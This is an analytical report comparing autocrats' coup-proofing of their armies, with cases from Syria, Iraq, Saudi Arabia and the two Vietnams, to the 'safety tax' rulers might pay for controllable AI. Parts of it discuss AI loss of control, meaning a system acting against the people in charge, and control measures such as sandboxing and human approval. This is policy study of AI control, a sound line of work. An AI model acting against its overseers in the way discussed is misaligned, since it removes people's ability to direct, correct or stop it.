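# Coup-proofed armies and the price autocrats would pay for controllable AI

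## The question and the terms it needs

Some rulers with dangerous neighbours deliberately keep their armies weak, because an army strong enough to hold off a foreign enemy is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Officers in many countries have tried to do so. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), by the RAND Corporation analyst James Quinlivan, counts fifty-five attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who took power there in November 1970, went to war with Israel three years later. His army had just received several hundred new Soviet tanks, but it kept them with the Republican Guard and two divisions in reserve instead of giving them to the divisions that opened the assault.

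Autocrats may face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. Governments want capable AI systems, but developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable system will do what its owners tell it. If the precautions that make a system obedient also make it weaker, slower to build or more expensive, an autocrat would have to decide how much of these drawbacks to accept. One who has accepted a weaker army for his own safety might accept weaker AI for the same reason. This matters because a common worry about AI is that states in a race will each drop precautions for fear of falling behind.

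No published work seems to make the full argument from coup-proofed armies to controllable AI. Scholars of coups have written about officers, and AI researchers have written about what developers give up to make AI safe, often with companies in mind. This report infers the steps that connect the two.

### Coups, loyalty and fighting power

A coup is the seizure of state power by a small group inside the state, usually with soldiers. Quinlivan takes his definition from Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*, in which plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to end the government's control of the rest. Assassination alone is not a coup, because coup plotters mean to take the ruler's place. Popular uprisings and foreign invasions are not coups either.

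Coup-proofing, in Quinlivan's words, is "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup." The rulers he studied, in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, filled the posts that matter most in a coup with kinsmen and co-religionists, and set several security agencies to watch the army and one another. Some measures make an officer less willing to rebel, such as appointing a general who is the ruler's cousin or who owes him his privileges. Others make an officer less able to rebel. The Saudi air force, for example, restricts fuel for training flights, which limits the range of its aircraft. Developers can likewise try to build an AI system that has no tendency to disobey, or limit what it could accomplish if it did.

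A parallel force is an armed body outside the regular army that a ruler keeps to protect himself against that army. Iraq's Republican Guard and the Saudi National Guard are examples. Quinlivan explains that such a force has to be loyal, and strong enough and close enough to engage any disloyal units near the centres of power, but need not match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. It should also answer to the ruler through a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. Ülgül and Demir, writing on Turkey, call the method counterbalancing and include border guards, secret police and bodyguards among the possible counterweights. Quinlivan's definition is narrower, because he thinks a parallel force needs the equipment of a real army.

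Military effectiveness means the fighting power an army gets from its resources. It is different from victory, because a badly run army can win by sheer numbers and a very good one can lose to an enemy several times its size. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) looks for effectiveness in how an army promotes officers, trains, arranges its commands and handles information, and argues that regimes under serious threat of a coup tend to waste the power they have.

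The problem is a case of the loyalty–competence trade-off, in which someone must choose between a safe subordinate and an able one because the able one is more dangerous. A ruler's choice may depend on the external threat, meaning the danger from other states or armed enemies rather than from his own officials and officers.

### Control over an AI system

Controllability is how reliably the people in charge of an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. This definition is close to the wording of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes the danger as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

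Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the people in charge and they cannot stop it. Published definitions differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at first required that there be no clear path back to control. The 2026 edition also includes cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that edition's definition.

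Both versions concern systems that operate outside "anyone's control", which omits a case that matters to an autocrat. If a surveillance system takes its orders from an ambitious general, the ruler has lost control of it even though the general has it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) allow for this case in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that even people who write at length about losing control seldom establish what control is, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control comes in degrees and always belongs to a particular person or group, so one party can have it where another has lost it.

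In an autocracy, the people in charge are the ruler and those who act for him. An AI system could act against them on its own, or officers or officials could use an obedient system against them. Only the first is loss of control in the sense used here. A precaution against one danger may not work against the other. For example, an off switch held by a general protects the ruler from the system itself but doesn't stop the general from using the system against him.

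Li Qiang, a scholar of military law in Beijing, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing and proposed one in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's centre for strategy and security (CISS). Under Li's definition, people lose control of an AI system if it fails to follow the objectives they intended or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Li then borrows two tests from the law on armed groups. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if, besides paying or arming it, the state organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" is a stricter test that requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. Li suggests that both tests apply by analogy when an AI system takes the place of the armed group. However, the tests were made to determine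 when a state is legally responsible for a group's acts, and they don't measure how likely the group is to turn against the state that backs it.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the capability, speed or money that someone gives up to make an AI system safe and controllable. It is also called the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano on 29 August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI; *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives the same history. Christiano had in mind a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what he wants and making it competent, and he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist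 on alignment."

Wiktionary's definition refers to human ethics and morality, while Christiano's remark was about an AI that does what its owner wants. The difference is large for autocrats, because a dictator may badly want obedience but have no use for a model that refuses harmful requests. Companies spend part of their safety budgets on producing such refusals, so their spending is a poor guide to what a dictator would pay for obedience.

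*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys everything useful about it, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Between these extremes, the entry gives two remedies from Christiano. Decision-makers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. The history of coup-proofing bears on decision-makers' willingness to accept the tax.

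A ruler might accept the tax in one form and refuse it in another. The plainest form is lower capability. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls this a performance tax, meaning that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "safety tax" only for capability lost through training a model on safety examples. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends fixing a safety target first, then measuring how much capability the model loses in reaching it, and treating the effort required as a separate quantity. Without a fixed target, a method can appear to sacrifice little capability because it achieves little safety.

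The tax can also take the form of delay. Leike counts the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one aligned well enough to release, which was about nine months for OpenAI's GPT-3. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race between the United States and China, treats the tax as extra computing and time that slow development.

Money pays for researchers, people who rate a model's answers, and computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines where this computing power comes from. A developer can take it from the customers who use its models or from the research that would make the next model more capable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts a method's complexity as part of its price, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training process. Money can also make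 up for some lost capability. If an aligned model needs two attempts at every task to match what the unaligned model does in one, Leike puts the tax at 100 per cent, and an owner with spare computing power can run the extra attempts.

Restricted use leaves a model's ability intact but stops its owner from using all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sandboxing, which prevents an AI agent from acting directly on the world and so rules out some tasks. Requiring human approval of a system's decisions has a similar effect, because the system has to wait for a person. Of all the forms, restricted use is the closest to keeping good troops away from the front.

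### Four premises

The argument from armies to AI needs four things to be true:

1. Rulers do pay for loyalty with military effectiveness.
2. Control of AI also costs capability.
3. Rulers see AI as a danger to themselves, as they see officers.
4. Rivalry with other states does not cancel the willingness to pay.

All of these are also questions of how much. A ruler who would give up a tenth of an AI system's usefulness for control might refuse to give up half.

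Whether rulers have weakened their armies to secure loyalty is a historical question. Case studies such as Quinlivan's and Talmadge's follow a few regimes closely enough to trace how a particular measure against coups hurt an army in the field. Statistics on many countries and wars can test whether the pattern extends beyond the cases scholars chose to study. The premise fails if coup-proofed armies fought badly for some other reason, such as poverty, or if the measures did them little harm.

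Evidence on how much control reduces an AI system's usefulness comes from experiments in which researchers compare a system with and without some safeguard. The premise could fail in either direction. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model the company had trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training, which amounts to a negative tax. If control generally worked like that, a ruler would choose the controllable system because it was better, whether or not he was willing to sacrifice usefulness for control. At the other extreme, control might reduce usefulness so much that the system was no longer worth having.

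A comparison of armies with AI systems can show whether a ruler has grounds to fear both in the same way, but it is harder to observe what he does fear. Laws, official statements and purchases show what authoritarian governments guard against, and purchases deserve more weight than statements. A ruler may think of an AI system as he thinks of a tank, as equipment that is dangerous only in the wrong hands, and would then concentrate on watching its operators. Or he may worry mainly about what a chatbot tells his subjects. He would then pay for censorship, a form of control that does little to stop a system from acting against him.

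The AI literature comes closest to the question when it discusses rivalry. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers would move to a cheaper supplier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends the point to states and finds evidence that the Americans and the Chinese are rationally keeping the tax low to go faster. The military record offers a more direct test. Some rulers faced a growing external threat while they still had reason to fear their own officers, so historians can compare what the same ruler did with the same army before and after the threat grew. Formal models, which put the ruler's choice into equations, can identify the conditions under which he would still give up performance for control during a race, but they cannot show whether those conditions hold for any actual government.

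## Comparative studies of coup-proofed armies

In the 1990s, Quinlivan studied the regimes of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, which had all survived wars, plots and unrest and protected themselves in much the same way. He identified five shared elements, which were trusted men in the key posts, parallel forces, rival security agencies, a real technical education for regular officers, and the money to pay for all this. The rulers opened less sensitive posts to people outside the trusted group, and each security agency had its own channel to the leadership.

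The list follows the political scientist Donald Horowitz's advice on preventing coups in ethnically divided countries. Horowitz pointed out that colonial powers had long recruited soldiers on similar principles.

In June 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to overthrowing the government despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime learned from this the value of having several security agencies, and their number grew afterwards.

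### The arithmetic of trust

A ruler who trusts only his own group, which Quinlivan calls a "community of trust", has to consider how many soldiers it can supply. The Saudi royal family made up about 0.2 per cent of the Saudi population, and Saddam Hussein's tribe about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's. Syria's rulers had a much larger base because the Asad family belongs to the Alawite religious minority, which made up about 12 per cent of Syrians.

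Out of every 1,000 Syrians, 120 were Alawites. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. Including men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4. By comparison, the United States has just over 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, and the conflict in Northern Ireland required as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000. The Alawites could just about have controlled the country by themselves, but only if nearly all their men had served full-time.

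Fighting a foreign army takes whole divisions. Quinlivan estimates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to provide the 10,000 or so lower-ranking soldiers in one division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. Iraq would have needed 70 million people, several times its actual population, for Saddam's tribe to be that large.

So a ruler who wants a large army must arm people he doesn't trust, and a parallel force makes this less dangerous. Quinlivan concludes that coup-proofing gave these regimes a larger army than they could have filled from the communities they trusted. This complicates the idea that rulers simply trade strength for safety. A coup-proofed army is weaker than a professional army with the same men and tanks, but it may be stronger than the small army a frightened ruler would otherwise dare to keep.

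### Where fighting power is lost

The units of a parallel force can be very good. They get better weapons and higher pay, and their soldiers serve longer, which leaves more time for training. Quinlivan identifies three problems that arise at higher levels of command, when commanders try to use the parallel force and the regular army together.

One problem is that the parallel force holds skills the whole army needs. Iraq concentrated its ability to attack on the ground in the Republican Guard, and Syria put its commandos in a Special Forces formation that also protected the regime. If the ruler withholds these units or releases them late, the rest of the army must fight without them. Separate chains of command add to the problem. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990, Nizar al-Khazraji, later said that the Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. That invasion succeeded, and Quinlivan thinks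 such armies can do well when they have time to plan and the ruler trusts the commanders, but do badly when they have to improvise.

The parallel force also becomes the army's reserve, because the regular units are posted on the borders and along invasion routes, leaving only the ruler's own troops free to move. In the 1973 war Syria sent its Republican Guard as a single brigade into a battle between divisions. The Guard seems to have lost many of its new T-62 tanks on the third day, when two of its battalions attacked on their own. The Israelis rated its performance "very mediocre".

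Finally, coup-proofed armies send new equipment to the front late. In 1973 Egypt gave its new Soviet tanks to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria gave its own to divisions it held back. The two countries are useful to compare because they fought the same enemy at the same time with tanks from the same supplier. However, Syria also intended those divisions to exploit a breakthrough, an ordinary reason to hold good troops back, so fear of a coup may explain only part of the decision.

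Saudi Arabia is an exception to the third drawback, since its regular front-line forces routinely get the best equipment in the country. The Saudis rely more on geography, stationing the regular army in distant military cities near the borders, with large National Guard garrisons between it and the capital. They have also declined to enlarge either force, which Quinlivan thinks may reflect fear of a more widely recruited army or a traditional disdain for regular soldiering.

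A parallel force can become a threat to the ruler. Hafez al-Asad put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defence Companies, which by the early 1980s had four brigades and first claim on the newest tanks. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. Asad brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into Damascus to reinforce the Republican Guard, and the two sides faced each other for weeks in early 1984 before Rifaat gave way. Asad then cut the Defence Companies down to an ordinary division. He survived because he had more than one parallel force. Saddam took a similar precaution after the 1991 Gulf War by forming a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

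### What became of the three regimes

Saddam's defences against a coup held in 1991. An American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, Kurds rebelled in the north, and a revolt that began among defeated soldiers around Basra spread in six days to Karbala, just south of Baghdad. Baghdad itself stayed quiet, with the police still at their posts and at least two Republican Guard brigades in the city, apparently untouched by the bombing. No coup succeeded, though many observers had expected defeat to bring one on within months.

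Quinlivan argued in 1999 that a coalition determined to remove Saddam would need to be able to destroy the parallel forces around the capital and should offer his supporters a way to survive. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and took Baghdad within weeks. In her doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Talmadge (2011) cites Iraq in 2003 as a large army that collapsed much faster than expected.

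The Asads ruled Syria until December 2024. Hafez's son Bashar had succeeded him in 2000 and survived thirteen years of civil war. On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the main armed opposition group, began an offensive with the limited aim of taking positions in the north and possibly Aleppo. *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime* (Belhadj Klaz, 2024) recounts that the rebels took Aleppo, Hama and Homs, then seized Damascus in only two days, 7 and 8 December. Elite units defended Homs and the capital, but the army put up almost no resistance. The regime's forces greatly outnumbered the rebels on paper, according to Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*.

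Scholars disagree about how far coup-proofing caused this. Belhadj Klaz blames coup-proofing directly. He argues that the intelligence services, which competed like gangs, had dominated and fragmented the army for decades, and that this led to the corruption and desertions that other analysts cite as causes. The army had won its earlier victories only because Iranian officers and the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah coordinated its units while Russia supplied air support.

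Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, judges the ruler's informal networks more favorably. He thinks they helped hold the army together during the civil war as well as keep Asad in power, and that the trouble came when Asad neglected them. Inflation wiped out the value of soldiers' pay. The army had recruited so heavily among Alawites that it shared in the impoverishment of a community that had already lost tens of thousands of men for the regime. Senior commanders may have given up when they saw that Russia, Iran and Hezbollah would not rescue them again.

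Belhadj Klaz argues that the measures that protected Asad from his officers ruined his army, while Sayigh argues that Asad stopped paying for the loyalty that protection depended on. Both explanations may be partly true. Both writers published within about a week of the collapse, before much evidence from inside the regime was available.

Syria's officers did not seize power even at the end of Asad's rule. Egyptian officers had removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 to protect their own position, and Algerian and Sudanese officers did the same to their presidents in 2019. Sayigh says that dozens of senior Syrian commanders were still in Damascus on the last day and may have told Asad that they would not fight for him. They lacked the political independence to take over. With rebels approaching the capital, the army's passivity was enough to bring Asad down. Quinlivan's claim that a regime need fear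 only its army's active opposition, "not its passivity", is true of coups but did not hold here.

The Saudi monarchy still rules. It has oil money and has long had American support, so its survival says little about coup-proofing alone.

These rulers gained long protection against coups. After two decades of frequent coups in Syria, the Asad family ruled for fifty-four years. Saddam was president for nearly twenty-four years. Their own officers never overthrew them, but neither regime could stop a determined enemy from outside the state once that enemy reached the capital. A ruler might still think this a worthwhile trade-off, because a coup could otherwise have removed him in his first year.

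Coup-proofing probably explains only part of why the regimes Quinlivan studied survived. He selected regimes that had lasted, so his cases cannot show how often rulers try the same methods and fail. He also notes that coups had become less popular in the leading Arab states by 1980 for other reasons, including that officers had lost prestige after military defeats and civilian technocrats had grown more important.

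### Four ways to run an army

Quinlivan's cases show what coup-proofing looks like, but not which rulers will adopt it. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) offers a theory of when rulers do so. It focuses on four activities that almost every army carries out for itself, and compares how armies perform them when a regime prepares for conventional war and when it guards against coups.

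| Activity | Suited to war | Suited to preventing coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Skilled officers rise, and those who perform badly lose their commands | Loyal officers rise, and proven skill in battle can end a career |
| Training | Small and large units hold frequent, realistic exercises | Units train little, rarely with live ammunition, and seldom in large numbers or near the capital |
| Command | Officers in the field make many decisions, under a single clear chain of command | Leaders at the top decide even small matters, often through several chains, and move officers frequently |
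| Information | Units share reports with one another and with political leaders | Officers may not confer freely, informers watch them, and subordinates hide bad news |

The two forms conflict because a coup requires many of the same abilities as a battle. Troops may follow a victorious general against the government as readily as against the enemy. A large exercise gives him a pretext to move tanks towards the capital. If he has real authority in the field, he can send his units back before the ruler hears of it. Officers who meet to compare battlefield reports can also use the meeting to plot.

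Armies rarely match either description exactly. Talmadge puts North Vietnam, Israel and the United States close to the war-fighting form. Her examples of the other form are Iraq for much of Saddam's rule, Argentina under its military government of 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. The war-fighting form takes money, people and organisation, so a state with no dangerous neighbour and no plans for conquest has little reason to adopt it. A poorly trained army therefore does not prove that its ruler fears a coup.

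### Why rulers deal with coups first

A regime that faces both a strong foreign enemy and a disloyal officer corps cannot organize its army to meet both threats at once. Talmadge expects it to guard against a coup in almost every case. Coups are fast, whoever moves first can take everything, and a leader who underestimates his officers seldom gets to correct the mistake. Protests usually need time to become revolutions, insurgents often do most of their fighting far from the capital, and even a full-scale war usually leaves a government some time to adapt before the enemy threatens its existence.

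Nobody can directly observe how much a ruler fears a coup, and it would be circular to infer the fear from the ruler's precautions and then use it to explain them. Talmadge therefore proposes two signs of this fear that an observer can check beforehand.

The first is weak political institutions. Where one man dominates both the army and the state, a rival needs to remove only him and perhaps a few people around him. Military governments have shown their own officers how to take power. But a well-organised ruling party can share power among the elite and manage disputes without violence, so some one-party dictatorships should be about as safe from coups as stable democracies.

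The second is a history of conflict between rulers and soldiers. A coup or coup attempt within living memory is the clearest case. Talmadge also looks for officers inherited from a colonial power or an earlier regime, deep social divisions between the leaders and the officer corps, insubordination, and civilians who would welcome military rule.

Her theory predicts that a ruler will start to run his army for war if he becomes convinced that a foreign enemy threatens him more than his officers do, beginning with the units least able to overthrow him. The change will probably be incomplete, because he still has some reason to fear a coup and because armies change slowly.

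### Two Vietnams

North and South Vietnam, from 1954 to 1975, make a good comparison because they had much in common. Both were poor, largely rural dictatorships that had emerged from French rule, and they shared much of their culture. Both had a great deal to lose, and political leaders in both countries constantly interfered in the army. If anything, the South had the stronger reason to fight well, and it received enormous American aid.

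South Vietnam also had both of Talmadge's warning signs. Ngo Dinh Diem, who took over a country with almost no working national institutions, kept power to himself and a few associates. In 1954 his army chief, a French citizen whom the French had chosen, boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Diem survived an assassination attempt in 1957, a coup attempt in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two pilots in 1962. A coup overthrew him in November 1963, and several military governments followed. Nguyen Van Thieu, who led the country for most of its remaining years, had also taken part in coup plots.

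South Vietnam's army largely matched the right-hand column of the table. As early as 1957, the head of the American advisory group noticed that officers who performed well were losing their jobs. Tran Van Don, a South Vietnamese general, later said that Thieu did not want good men in leading positions because he feared they would mount a coup. Officers who worked closely with the Americans, often the most capable ones, came under special suspicion because the Americans were widely thought to have endorsed the coup against Diem.

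South Vietnam's army hardly trained, although it had the facilities and the Americans gave training high priority. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of its manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4 per cent did a month or more. Diem sent orders straight from the palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and Thieu kept separate chains of command for the paratroopers, marines and rangers, so that they could call on one force if another rebelled. Under Diem, a secret party run by his brother placed so many informers on senior officers' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

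The North had neither warning sign. The Communist Party had been building its organisation since the 1930s, many senior leaders held both party and military posts, and the country had never had a coup attempt. American intelligence concluded in 1959 that the regime was unlikely to face a significant internal threat. The North's army promoted officers mainly for military skill, although party membership helped. It practised both small-unit tactics and large operations, often rehearsing attacks on a model of the target, and its units met regularly to discuss their mistakes.

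Yet the party never gave up control of the army. It kept political officers in every unit and, from 1952, required them to approve commanders' orders. This caused friction, and Talmadge cites a few reliable reports of commanders shooting their political officers. As the war with the South escalated, the political officers lost influence and left combat decisions to the commanders. The North's rulers thus had both firm control and an effective army. The party had made the army's officers loyal by drawing many of them from its own ranks, so it had much less need to keep them weak.

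South Vietnam's 1st Division operated near the northern border, far from Saigon, where it could do little to help or hinder a coup. Between 1964 and 1966 its commanders sided with Buddhist and student protesters against the government. Saigon sent three airborne battalions under Colonel Ngo Quang Truong, who put the movement down. By then some fifty thousand communist fighters, including regular troops from the North, had moved into the area.

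Thieu promoted Truong and gave him the division. Truong had little interest in politics and a strong record as a commander. He chose battalion commanders for their skill and trained his men regularly and realistically. Talmadge finds that the division's performance in battle became "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the North's units. She bases this on major battles between 1963 and 1975, chosen partly because American forces took little or no part in them.

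Thieu's choice of Truong supports the idea that a ruler will accept an able officer where the danger of a coup is low and the enemy is close. It also shows how much Thieu valued loyalty, because Truong had proved his loyalty by suppressing a revolt before he got the command.

That trust did not last. By March 1975, when the North began its final offensive, Truong commanded the whole northern region and had become a national figure. Thieu apparently feared a coup and moved the airborne troops from Truong's region back to Saigon to protect himself. His fear had some basis, as Nguyen Cao Ky, a former premier, later admitted that he had begun sounding out officers that month about removing Thieu. Thieu then told Truong to give up most of the region. Six days later he agreed to let Truong defend Hue, but almost at once he sent a message that Truong read as an order to leave the city.

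The 1st Division broke up in the retreat. Ships did not arrive where they were supposed to, some soldiers drowned while waiting, and fewer than half of the troops due for evacuation reached Da Nang. Those who did left to look for their families. Good promotion and training within one division could not make up for how Saigon commanded the army above the division level. Quinlivan also placed the main damage from coup-proofing at that level.

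The United States had long protected South Vietnam from the consequences of having a weak army. When Southern units fought badly, the Americans tended to send more help, so Thieu and his predecessors had less reason to reform. Russia, Iran and Hezbollah later let Bashar al-Asad keep a weak army in much the same way. Each army collapsed when it faced a major offensive without that help.

### The dispute over skilled officers

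Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about whether a ruler who fears a coup wants competent officers. Quinlivan thinks he does, at least in a narrow technical sense. An untrained officer might attempt a coup by driving a few tanks to the palace, but a trained one will assume that he may have to defeat the parallel force in battle, and will want several times its strength. He must then recruit more units and plotters, and send more messages that the security agencies can intercept. He will also want detailed plans, which take time.

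Talmadge argues that rulers who fear a coup often limit their army's skill, because a capable army is more dangerous to them. Her evidence from South Vietnam is strong. Quinlivan's main evidence for the opposite view is that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all built complete systems of military education, from cadet academies to staff colleges. But having military schools does not show that a regime wants skilled officers. South Vietnam had them too, and the American commander there, William Westmoreland, called its academy "a dumping ground for inept officers".

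Quinlivan and Talmadge may disagree partly because they studied different regimes. Quinlivan's argument works only if a strong parallel force can already block a coup, since otherwise a skilled officer would calculate that his coup could succeed. Talmadge considers this possibility but doubts that such a force would satisfy a ruler in serious danger, because even a very good one might lose to an effective regular army. They still conflict over Iraq, which Quinlivan counts among the regimes that fostered expertise and Talmadge among those that suppressed it. The date may matter, because Iraq's army improved late in its war with Iran. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes this improvement to a shift in how Saddam saw the threats against him.

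The dispute suggests two ways a ruler might give up some of AI's benefits to keep control of it. A ruler who followed Quinlivan's logic would accept a very capable system and surround it with monitors and counterweights, though he might lose much of its benefit through the way he used it. One who behaved like Thieu would want a less capable system.

### What paired cases can prove

Talmadge compares countries that resemble each other in wealth, population, culture and type of government, so that these cannot easily explain why one army fought better. According to its publisher, her book adds a second pair, Iran and Iraq in their war of 1980 to 1988. Close study also lets her trace how a ruler's fear led to an order and how that order affected the fighting, as with the recall of the airborne troops in 1975. Casualty figures alone would be misleading, because losses can be low when an army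 is skilled, as the Americans were in the Gulf War, or when it runs away, as South Korea's army did in 1950.

North and South Vietnam also differed in ways other than coup-proofing. The North had the stronger claim to nationalism, and its army had years of experience from fighting the French. Talmadge answers that South Vietnam's 1st Division fought well without unusual nationalism, and that the North's advantages were far from secure in the late 1950s, when Diem nearly destroyed the communist organisation in the South. She also suggests that nationalism may have helped the North mainly by making its rulers safe from coups. That is plausible, but it means that her explanation and the one based on nationalism predict much the same thing.

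The 1st Division is the better test because it can be compared with other units from the same country, but it differed from them in several ways at once. It had an exceptional commander and a dangerous enemy nearby, as well as better promotion practices and training. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

A rival theory puts more weight on soldiers' will to fight. In *Endurance and War* (2014), the political scientist Jasen Castillo argues that armies hold together in adversity when the regime firmly controls society through ideology and coercion, and that they fight well when officers are free to train them without political interference. An army with neither advantage collapses quickly, as France's did in 1940. In a review of the book in *Roundtable 9-9* (Downes, Green and colleagues, 2017), Talmadge agreed that Castillo's argument helps to explain the South Vietnamese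 army's collapse, but objected that the North's army was highly cohesive without being free of political interference. She also doubted that will and skill can be separated neatly, because good training persuades soldiers that they and their leaders can win.

Castillo's theory could explain much of what happened in 1975 without reference to coups, since soldiers who had never felt much loyalty to the government had little reason to die for it. The theory is less able to explain why Thieu pulled good troops away from the front. The case for coup-proofing as a cause is strongest for decisions like this, in which a ruler gave up something of obvious military value, most likely because he feared his own officers.

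Talmadge calls her Vietnam comparison a "plausibility probe", a first test of whether a theory deserves further work. She picked evenly matched pairs, which helps to isolate a cause but is less useful for learning how common it is. Researchers also can't estimate from a few cases how much fighting power an average ruler gives up for safety, or how much more he would give up if he were more afraid.

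## What rulers did when the external threat grew

The best evidence on whether a foreign rival makes a ruler less cautious about coups comes from rulers who ran the same army before and after the rival became more dangerous. Saddam Hussein changed how he ran his army in the sixth year of his eight-year war with Iran. Stalin killed many of his senior commanders while Germany rearmed, then came to depend on those who were left. China has fought no major war since 1979, but its leaders' choice of generals over four decades offers a rough test of how rivalry affects rulers in peacetime.

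### Iraq's first six years of war

Iraq had ten coups and coup attempts and two armed rebellions in the decade before the Ba'ath Party seized power in 1968 (McMahon 2015, *Protecting the State*). The party's leaders had good reason to expect another coup, so they purged officers they distrusted and took away much of the army's freedom to act without orders from Baghdad. Saddam, who became president in 1979, gave the most sensitive posts to fellow Ba'athists and Sunni Arabs, especially men from the area around his home town. Sunni Arabs made up less than a quarter of the population, while about 85 per cent of the regular army was Shia.

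Saddam seems to have believed his regime's slogan that the good military man is the good Ba'athist, so he apparently did not think he was sacrificing skill for loyalty. The invasion of Iran in September 1980 proved him wrong. Iran's armed forces were in disarray after the 1979 revolution, but Iraq's loyal commanders, leading troops who had trained little, advanced so slowly that the Iranians had time to recover. By the summer of 1982 Iran had retaken most of its lost territory and invaded Iraq.

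Saddam made small changes after these defeats. He replaced commanders who had failed with others who had equally close ties to the regime, some of whom did well. Pelletiere and Johnson, two analysts whom McMahon cites, thought competence had become the main basis for promotion by 1984. But a better general could do little with an army that waited for orders. Saddam kept the regular troops in fixed defences near the front and held the Republican Guard behind them to deal with any breakthrough, which let him control operations from the capital. He used the Guard sparingly. After it helped capture the Iranian city of Khorramshahr in 1980, he soon called it back.

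Fear of a coup was probably not the only reason for Iraq's poor start. Woods, Murray and colleagues (2010), who interviewed five former Iraqi commanders for *Project 1946*, concluded that when the war began, neither the generals nor the politicians had a clear idea of how to win it. They also found that an army with little schooling struggled to absorb modern weapons and methods. Woods and colleagues warn that former generals have reputations to protect, but these findings reflect poorly on the generals.

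On the night of 9 February 1986, during a storm, Iran attacked the Faw peninsula, which gives Iraq its access to the Persian Gulf. The regular troops there panicked and abandoned much of their equipment. Iraqi commanders thought the attack was a diversion from a larger one on Basra and did not send reinforcements for 48 hours. By then more than 30,000 Iranians had occupied 320 square miles. The Republican Guard came from Baghdad along one of only three roads through the marshes, within range of Iranian guns. It suffered losses and stopped the advance, but Iran kept the peninsula.

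Saddam wanted a quick success to make up for losing Faw. In May his army took Mehran, a largely abandoned Iranian town 106 miles from Baghdad, and he offered to exchange it for the Faw peninsula. Iran refused. The Iraqis had failed to take the heights around the town, partly because Saddam was reluctant to commit his best troops. Iranian forces gathered on the heights and drove the Iraqis out in early July. Mehran mattered little in itself, but Iraq had now lost two important battles in five months, and Iran's leaders believed they could win the war.

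### What Saddam changed

Saddam reconsidered how he ran the army at meetings in July 1986, just after the defeat at Mehran, and in March 1987, after heavy fighting near Basra. His commanders wanted to leave their fixed defences and attack with tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft working together. Such attacks depend on front-line officers making quick decisions on their own, and Saddam reluctantly gave them that authority. Talmadge, drawing on declassified documents, finds that Saddam changed his policy in all four activities she studies, from promotion to the handling of information.

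The Republican Guard, which had only two brigades when the war began, changed most. The regime closed the universities and directed their students into the Guard, which soon grew from one division to four. Students were attractive recruits because they could learn complicated tactics quickly and the regime had favoured its own supporters in university admissions. Joining gave the students a connection to the palace. Saddam later added nine brigades to the existing sixteen, and by some counts the Guard ended with 28. The regime now promoted Guard officers on merit and gave them more freedom in command, and their units rehearsed attacks at full scale.

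In January 1987 Iran launched its largest attack of the war, towards Basra. The Iranians pushed back Iraq's regular army, but the Guard counterattacked and defeated them. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in about 36 hours, with Guard units supplying 60 per cent of the troops. Four more offensives succeeded in the following months, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

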